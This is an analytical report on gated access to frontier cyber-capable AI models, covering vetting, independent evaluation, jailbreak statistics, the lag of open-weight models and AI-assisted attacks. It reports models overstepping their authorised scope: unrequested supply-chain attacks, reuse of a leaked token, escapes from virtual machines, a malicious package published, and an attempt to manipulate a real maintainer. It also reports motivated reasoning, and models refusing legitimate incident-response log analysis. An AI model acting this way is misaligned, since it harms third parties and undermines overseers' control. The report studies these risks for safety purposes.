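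OpenAI has a comparable partner programme. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the companies that can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services.

For a hospital with no security engineers, having a supplier run the model may be more useful than direct access. But it can't ask the model to follow up a suspicious result, and a code scanner won't check the hospital's network settings. Some of the risk also moves to the supplier, whose staff can use the model directly and may hold reports on many customers' weaknesses.

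### A model that exceeds an honest user's instructions

The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that a model can attack something its user never meant it to touch, however carefully the developer has vetted that user. An access programme therefore needs evidence that the model stays within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions covered by its user's permission to test.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to do this. OpenAI's main evidence is a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, which includes a service that the model isn't authorised to attack. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber left that service alone in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) adds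 that GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in every run when given the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment.

This is a large improvement. In 1,000 such runs, the older model would stray about 55 times on average, while the newer one would have about an even chance of straying at least once, if the runs are independent. Customers who run many agents would still need a way to catch the runs that stray.

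The result may also not carry over to other situations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model's training included a simulation of the same incident, so the test probably resembled that training. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cyber preparedness work, acknowledged that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

AISI got a much worse result from a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with something the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were unrequested and hit targets outside the authorised scope. AISI ran all the tests in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

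OpenAI, however, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both claims may be true, since AISI tested an earlier version on different tasks. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the increase could come from Astra succeeding where GPT-5.6 Sol tried and failed. That would still matter for a release decision, because a skilled model does more damage when it exceeds its scope. The comparison also makes it hard to rely on a developer's general statement that a new model is better aligned.

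Unclear instructions can make an agent more likely to act outside its scope. In other AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. In one, it reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause. Professional testers are used to writing down what is in scope, but a small organisation using an agent for the first time may not know that it needs to.

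OpenAI advises customers to define the scope, run agents in isolated environments and review risky actions, but isolation may not be enough against the strongest models. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to escape virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions, but customers' sandboxes may be weaker.

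Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that OpenAI treats a model's own conduct as a separate condition for release. It doesn't show how reliable a model has to be, since OpenAI's framework has no pass mark for this.

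### Who has to wait

Organisations with security staff and certificates can pass vetting much more easily than those without, and they tend to be better protected already. Small organisations can still enter Anthropic's programme because an individual can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. Red Team Access will be harder for a young testing firm to get. If the firm lacks an accreditation or a similar credential, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, among other requirements.

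Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic charged Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, and now charges $8 for Mythos 5.2. Large searches are still expensive. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, which produced 948 working exploits, cost $1.2 million. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion subsidy programme for defenders with few resources, including governments.

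An organisation's location can affect its access to a model more than its money does. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could not have restored a foreign hospital's access by vetting it more thoroughly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors at the suspension that followed.

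Anthropic also considers where an applicant is based. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the local legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. These concerns are sensible, because a government that can order a company to share its account can bypass every other check. But a water utility could fail this test because of its country's laws, even if it has done nothing wrong.

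The usual reply is that defenders without access still benefit from fixes to shared software, and output-only products extend that benefit to code they wrote themselves. This argument is good for routine work but weaker for emergencies. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July attack. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed that problem, but it does so only for organisations that join before an attack, because even a two-day review is too slow once an intruder is inside.

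Some researchers also think Blue is too limited. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, they complain that it leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. These researchers can apply for Red, but it requires separate approval, and they would have to show that their work needs it.

### Stolen accounts and misuse by members

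Each person given access adds another account that an attacker might steal. If all of Glasswing's roughly 200 members filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have the loosest restrictions Anthropic offers. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of losing control of their account in a year, Anthropic should expect about five such losses a year. The rate is invented, but it illustrates why a programme this large has to plan for stolen accounts even if everyone in it is careful.

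Requiring a hardware key stops most attempts to trick someone into revealing a password, and limiting access to registered internet addresses makes a stolen login useless elsewhere. Neither rule stops an intruder who controls an approved employee's computer, or an employee who misuses the model. The developers rely on background checks and monitoring for those cases.

Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, except when customers with an existing exemption use the programme for internal work. These customers may have good reasons, such as secrecy obligations, but some people with reduced safeguards will leave less of a record for investigators than ordinary users of Fable 5 do. Anthropic plans to close this gap with a system that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

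OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's programme pages describe these controls in detail but don't report how many approved accounts either company has suspended or found to be compromised. Publishing those numbers would help a great deal in deciding whether to admit more people. A low rate of misuse would support doing so, provided the company could show that its monitoring was good enough to detect it.

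### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls selective access a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. The companies also have a commercial interest in those decisions. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to sell more to businesses. A security firm that is refused access could therefore be competing with the company that refused it, or with a rival that the company admitted.

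Published criteria are better than invitations because applicants can see what they need to provide. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its programme page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in reviewing every new applicant. That adds some public accountability for Americans, but it means a foreign power grid operator is also screened by a government that has no duty to protect it. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for running large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals and admit defenders whom neither the companies nor the US government had a strong reason to favour.

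## Evaluation by people outside the restricted group

Vetting who can use a model also limits who can check the developer's claims about it. Most of the evidence on Mythos-class and GPT-6 models comes from the companies that built them, organisations those companies admitted, and a few government institutes. Many of these testers are excellent, but there are few of them and they mostly work on popular, well-maintained software. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a small utility or if millions of people used the models.

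### Who has tested the models

| Tester | Models and access | Safeguards | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, including pre-release versions | Some off for tests of ability, on for jailbreak tests | Scores, methods and a report on an accident in its own testing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Fable 5, with its old and new safeguards | On | No report of its own; Anthropic relayed its verdict |
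| XBOW | Early access to Mythos Preview | Not what the test measured | Comparisons with other models, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Not what the test measured | Success rates by type and difficulty of task |
| Glasswing partners | Mythos models, mostly on their own code | Fewer than on public models | Case studies from some partners; totals through Anthropic |
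| Academics | Mostly public models, including Fable 5 | On | Their own papers |
| Bug-bounty participants | Fable 5 | On | Anthropic published the overall result |

The two government institutes differ most in what they publish. AISI regularly reports results awkward for developers. CAISI also has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, but the public may not see much of that work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause can't have been total.

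Even a tester with good access may not get to test the version that the public uses. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated the model's safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

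Academics usually have less access than any of these testers. *Code-Augur* (2026) complains that Mythos is restricted and that Fable's guardrails rule out security research. Its researchers instead built their bug-finding agent on other models. Using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had already reported. The researchers picked a library that they knew contained the flaw, so this doesn't show that the agent would have found it in a search of a thousand projects. Their complaint is partly out of date, since Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for flaws.

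The broadest independent study of Mythos Preview, by Epoch AI, relied on public evidence. Many of the scores it combined came from developers' own documents, and Epoch AI couldn't get the company XBOW to confirm details of XBOW's benchmark. A study like this can catch exaggerated claims but not problems that nobody with access has reported.

### What XBOW found

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten of the company's experts tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. Their main benchmark uses versions of open-source web applications that have known vulnerabilities. The model can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it demonstrates a working way to use the flaw.

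This benchmark produced the finding that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. XBOW plotted the results as odds, or hits per miss. The Decoder puts these at about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%. A defender using Mythos Preview instead of GPT-5.5 would therefore find only a few more flaws in every hundred, but would miss about 30% fewer.

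Mythos Preview was weaker at judging what was safe to do. On a test of whether a script could run without affecting the target website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the small model Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so the comparison with Opus is fairer. Mythos Preview often approved scripts that broke the spirit of the rules but not their wording. Such mistakes are worrying for a small organisation that uses the model to test its only live system.

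Ziegler doesn't give the number of cases in the main benchmark, so readers can't work out its margin of error. The benchmark also used flaws that were already known, and some may have been in the models' training data. XBOW has a commercial interest in its conclusion that access to a running site matters more than source code, because it sells tests of running sites. But it also doubted the model's value for money, which is hard to explain as flattery of Anthropic.

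### What partners' results leave out

Glasswing partners tend to have well-maintained code with fewer flaws to find, so their discovery figures may understate what an attacker would find in neglected software. They also tend to have expert staff who can check findings and fix flaws quickly, so their results overstate how well an ordinary organisation would cope.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, argues that language models do best on code similar to their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Mythos is probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. But an attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing knowledge. Anthropic's engineers might not know enough to anticipate such an attack, and fifty large companies can't easily test for it.

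Partners also have an interest in keeping their access, which Anthropic can withdraw. Some sell security products and benefit from a sense of urgency. They may still report their results accurately, but outsiders often can't ask them. Anthropic declined to name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, according to AFP's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). In *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*, Vicens quotes a researcher with early access who played down the model's importance, but only anonymously, saying that AI had already been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with".

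These problems make Anthropic's largest number hard to interpret. In October the company said partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the figures came from 33 reports and that organisations had sorted their findings differently.

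If each report came from a different partner, those partners averaged about 3,900 vulnerabilities each. For the total to be five times higher, the other 167 or so partners would have to average about 3,100. That is possible, but partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer. Anthropic may also have made its estimate in another way.

Outsiders can't check most of the open-source findings either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities and confirmed 1,726. That is 90.8% of those reviewed, but they were probably not a random sample. The share of real flaws among all the candidates could be anywhere from 7.5% to 99%, depending on how many of the remaining 21,119 are real. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would estimate that share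 to within about five percentage points and take about a fifth of the effort already put into reviewing.

A small group of testers will also miss approaches that a large number of users would try, and the terms of a test can narrow the search further. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a $25,000 OpenAI bounty for jailbreaking GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, which covered a single desktop product and admitted researchers by application. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, so a well-funded attacker may get more out of a model than its testers did.

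### Publishing more without helping attackers

The essay on Schneier's site calls for independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil-society researchers. Its main example is the false-alarm rate. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that its security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it did not report how often the unfiltered model flagged harmless code. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms takes many more skilled people to use than one that raises few, which affects both attackers and defenders.

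Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of particular flaws until users have installed the fixes. Publishing some totals would also be risky. If Anthropic announced that one small encryption library had 12 critical flaws awaiting patches, attackers would know where to look.

A false-alarm rate across a thousand projects could still be published, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it about any one project. An auditor could also inspect the secret findings and publish only a verdict. Once details are public, outsiders can check the findings themselves. Of the first 27 published findings with entries in the CVE catalogue, Mythos Preview had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring. In one case, the attack required a privileged internal credential, which Help Net Security cites as an example of something source code alone rarely reveals.

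Published totals need to be broken down by type of misbehaviour, because a total can fall while one type becomes more frequent. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that flags for searching for login credentials became more frequent.

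US policy has moved towards secrecy. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which the government may get up to 30 days of early access, and ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). Secret tests have some advantages, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that people can't easily contest a decision based on evidence they can't see. A member of Congress was also worried by the reported pause at CAISI and wrote to the White House about it (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

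When the government suspended Fable 5, outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. A short public report from CAISI would have helped. It could have listed which weaker models reproduced the result and withheld the prompts.

### What a clean test proves

If testers make n independent attempts to break a model's safeguards and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is roughly 3/n. This is the value of p at which the probability of n failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 0.05.

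| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. After 1,000 trials without a success, a developer still can't rule out a rate of 3,000 successes per million attempts, and a popular service can receive a million attempts quickly.

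Anthropic recently gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. If the 50 trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6%. But five attempts at the same challenge start from much the same request, so a classifier that blocks one will probably block all five. If the test amounts to only ten independent trials, the bound rises to 26%. Both bounds apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers can word theirs differently.

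Hours of expert testing fit the formula even less well. An expert learns from each failure and may try hundreds of prompts in an hour, many of them variations on one idea. Ten experts with the same training may also share a blind spot. If every hour did have the same independent chance of producing a jailbreak, 1,000 hours without one would still be consistent with a rate of about one every 333 hours. An hour of expert testing is much more likely to produce a jailbreak than an hour of casual use, so counting hours overstates the danger from public use, except by skilled attackers.

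Unlike random faults, jailbreaks are repeatable. Somebody who finds a reliable one can reuse or share it, and the success rate for everyone who has it rises from nearly zero to nearly one. Attackers can also automate the search. In February, AISI described a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's tests of Astra partly account for this. OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and counted a defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model with a 99.9% chance of refusing each attempt, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of refusing all of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards, so the whole system should do better. The attackers also differed from those used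 in training, so the results are better evidence of how the model handles new methods, but people may still invent a method that no automated attacker tried.

### The danger of adding testers

Giving more people unrestricted models to test would also make accidents more likely. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing agents in July with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison quotes AISI's finding that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to manipulate the maintainer of a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

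When AISI later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model gave invalid reasons for thinking the person was part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) interprets this as motivated reasoning, in which the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to notice when it has left the test.

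Anthropic had worse accidents in exercises that one partner built. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes four accidents in which the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them had leaked to get into a real security company's database. When Anthropic repeated the scenarios, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

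These were specialist testers, and a hospital's IT department would probably make more configuration mistakes. Wider trials should therefore run on machines that a specialist team has isolated, or use a product that takes in code and returns findings. Isolation makes the trials somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to outside testers. This is a reasonable start, but somebody also has to check that the testers use them.

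### Trials that would reach further

The UK government has run a small trial outside the AI industry. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code. The teams recorded 407 findings and fixed all the critical weaknesses. Running the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The teams concluded that how the process around a model was designed mattered more than which model they used.

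This trial is closer to ordinary use than most of the evidence, but specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre helped, and the code had passed checks before publication. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the same teams would have found with the same time and their usual tools. A second phase will add more departments and private code.

A stronger version would give a random selection of hospitals, councils and utilities access to a model, while the rest spent the same staff time on existing methods. After 90 days, independent testers would count the exploitable flaws left on running systems. Suppose 40% of organisations would normally fix all their serious flaws in that time, and the model raised this to 60%. Detecting the difference with 80% power, the usual standard, would take about 95 organisations in each group, which is a large trial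 but smaller than the Glasswing programme.

Researchers could test the model on randomly chosen software instead of relying on famous projects or impressive findings. They could divide software into groups, such as medical devices, industrial controls and small open-source libraries, and draw the same number of products from each. They would need the owners' permission, and refusals would bring back some of the selection bias, so they should publish how many owners refused. The number of products in which the model found nothing would be as useful to know as its best discovery.

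Testers in other countries would try the model on different software and rely less on one government's account. India has planned tests of its Aadhaar identity system and Infosys's banking platform Finacle, but Business Today's *Indian government, tech firm join forces to test Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* reports that India was negotiating access to Mythos with US officials. Meanwhile, many Indian companies were using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator that needs US permission to run a test is only partly independent, even if it can publish what it likes.

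Staged release could provide evidence from real use. In SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular said Anthropic was already rehearsing general release "one controlled cohort at a time". A rehearsal is a much better test if the developer writes down beforehand what result would stop the rollout. Otherwise, a company that has already announced the next stage will be tempted to dismiss each problem as minor.

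Developers can also use the 3/n formula to decide how much to expand access at each stage. If a stage has n users and no detected serious misuse, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n per user. Whatever the size of n, a next stage with ten times as many users could therefore have up to 30 cases, while one with twice as many could have up to six. If monitoring catches only half of all misuse, these figures double. They also apply only if new users resemble the old ones, which is least likely when a developer moves from vetted organisations to the public, so that step should be especially small.

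A stopping rule needs a precise trigger. Before releasing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could have promised to suspend it if anyone used it to build an exploit that Opus 4.8 couldn't build. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, Fable 5 would have stayed available under that rule, but Anthropic would have suspended it under a stricter rule covering any working exploit. People would still have disagreed about which rule was right, but they could have argued about it before the release, and an outside tester could have checked whether the trigger had been met.

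## How soon attackers get comparable models, and what they have done with them

If a release rule compares a new model with what people can already use, the baseline changes every time somebody else releases a model. Anthropic can restrict who uses Mythos, but that doesn't let it control how soon attackers get something similar. A rival can sell access to an equally capable model or publish its weights, and others can steal or distil Mythos.

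Ordinary hacking tools have been stolen and used in attacks before. Nolan recounts that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency, and that attackers later used some of the code in WannaCry.

Because attackers need only one of these routes to work, the expected wait is shorter than the wait for any single route. Commey gives each route its own rate and adds the rates. To take invented numbers, suppose a careless rival would take 12 months on average to offer a substitute, an open-weight developer would take 8, and a thief would take 60 to steal the model. The combined rate is 1/12 + 1/8 + 1/60 per month, so the average wait is about 4.4 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to 4.8 months. The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but it shows why a developer can't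 use its own security alone to estimate how long a restriction will work.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with other models, tools and skills. If existing models can exploit 60 of 100 flaws and a new one can exploit those 60 plus another 10, the marginal risk comes only from the additional 10. Anthropic's jailbreak scale uses the same idea to score capability gain.

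Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that smaller models may be able to match Mythos's results, but only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better supporting tools. A release could therefore help a beginner a great deal while adding little for an expert team.

The added risk also depends on the safeguards of the model used for comparison. An open-weight model that only matches GPT-5.5 still adds risk, because OpenAI can block requests to GPT-5.5 and close accounts. The fair comparison is with what attackers can get GPT-5.5 to do in practice.

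Marginal risk is a poor standard if every developer compares its model only with the latest release. If ten releases in a row each raise attackers' ability by 10%, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply that ability by about 2.6. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

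Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model with the same score as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January. The Decoder reports a hacking-specific figure from Lyptus Research, which used 291 offensive tasks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer cyber estimate from October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

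| Measurement | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, May | Offensive cyber tasks, by how long they take a human | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

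AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap appeared to be narrowing by July. Epoch used different tests, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. But a wider gap would be unsurprising after the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat that jump.

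A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag in Epoch AI's general estimate corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how uneven the gap is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first to do this only about three months earlier. On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The difference was much bigger on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20.

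The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If Moonshot trained on answers from models that refuse to build exploits, its own model would have had few exploits to learn from. Safeguards on a released model would then slow down imitators as well as users, but the evidence for this is thin.

None of these lags measures how long a particular attacker has to wait. Commey notes that Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, and that Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. A state agency can get those easily, and a criminal can rent them or pay someone else who hosts the model, but a small hospital would find it harder.

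Other open models are cheap to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

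### Anthropic's forecast at the end of 2026

Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first closed rival came earlier than that, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been close to Mythos Preview since April. By August, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones. In September, GPT-6 Astra went well beyond Mythos Preview's level. It is less clear whether "many" companies have such models, because most published results are for OpenAI and Anthropic.

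The more worrying part of the forecast was that companies might release such models without safeguards. OpenAI used safeguards, so open-weight models are the greater concern. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 has reached the capability of Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, it matches the best closed models of roughly February to April, so it could be level with Mythos Preview or only with the models that came just before it. That difference is large, because Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay six months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview around May 2027, near the end of Anthropic's window.

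Attackers may have caught up early at exploiting flaws that already have a public fix. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Mythos Preview caused alarm in the spring partly because it could do similar work. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can monitor its use.

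Results from November also show a small gap on network attacks. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of tasks in two tests by the company Vals AI, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced restricted cyber model. But the models followed multi-step instructions on simulated networks, which is easier than planning an attack from scratch.

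Building exploits for new flaws still seems harder for open models. In October, maintainers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports tests of how quickly models could adapt an exploit for these flaws to a new target. Frontier models took hours, and the open models tested never managed it. Open models therefore give attackers a partial substitute for Mythos that works better for some tasks than others.

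### Why open weights need a stricter test

When someone finds a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic can retrain a classifier, close accounts or withdraw the model. Moonshot can do none of this for copies of Kimi K3 that other people run, and those people can often train it to stop refusing.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

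A developer should therefore judge an open-weight release as if the safeguards were already gone. It also has to allow for later improvements, because attackers can combine the weights with better tools or train them further for hacking. Nor can it gather evidence from a staged rollout, because it can't start small and stop if something goes wrong, as it could with a closed release.

Removable safeguards are still worth including because they may deter casual users who don't know how to remove them. But they are not a reason to think the release is safe against a capable attacker.

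### The case for releasing weights

The July break-in at Hugging Face provides the best recent argument for open models. According to Commey, the company's response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. It first tried frontier models through commercial services, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

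Running a model locally has other advantages for defenders. A hospital can do so without sending patient data or a list of its security weaknesses to another company, and no vendor can alter the model or cut off access. No government could have switched off downloaded copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which foreign users lost overnight in June. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, is possible only with access to the weights. Downloadable weights also let independent researchers do this work if they can't get into an access programme.

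These are strong reasons to have good open models, but weaker reasons to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, even though CAISI judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. Reading attack logs doesn't require a model that can build new browser exploits. A developer could also give vetted responders a copy of a stronger model to run on their own servers without publishing it, although each copy would give someone another chance to steal the weights.

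### Recorded attacks

There have been clear cases of attackers using AI since the spring, but it is much harder to find out which model they used or how much difference it made. Most of the public cases date from October and November, after a run of serious flaws and break-ins that some people called "Black October".

| Case | What investigators report | What they know about AI's role |
|---|---|---|
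| More than 100 companies hacked | A cybercriminal was behind the campaign | Agents reportedly did the hacking autonomously |
| ARTEX | An attacker used this tool against hundreds of organisations | The tool automated the attacks |
| PHP flaws | Attackers took over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls | Signs of AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit |
| Cisco Expressway | Attackers took control of devices at an organisation | An unidentified AI assistant helped with the scripts |
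| MONAI Label | The US cyber agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | AI agents used it to gain full control of a system |
| French supermarket refrigerators | An attack took place | Speculation only |

The first two cases are the best evidence of AI working at scale. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites Reuters for the first and Microsoft for the second. Microsoft described the ARTEX attacks as "targeting" hundreds of organisations, so the attacker may have got into far fewer.

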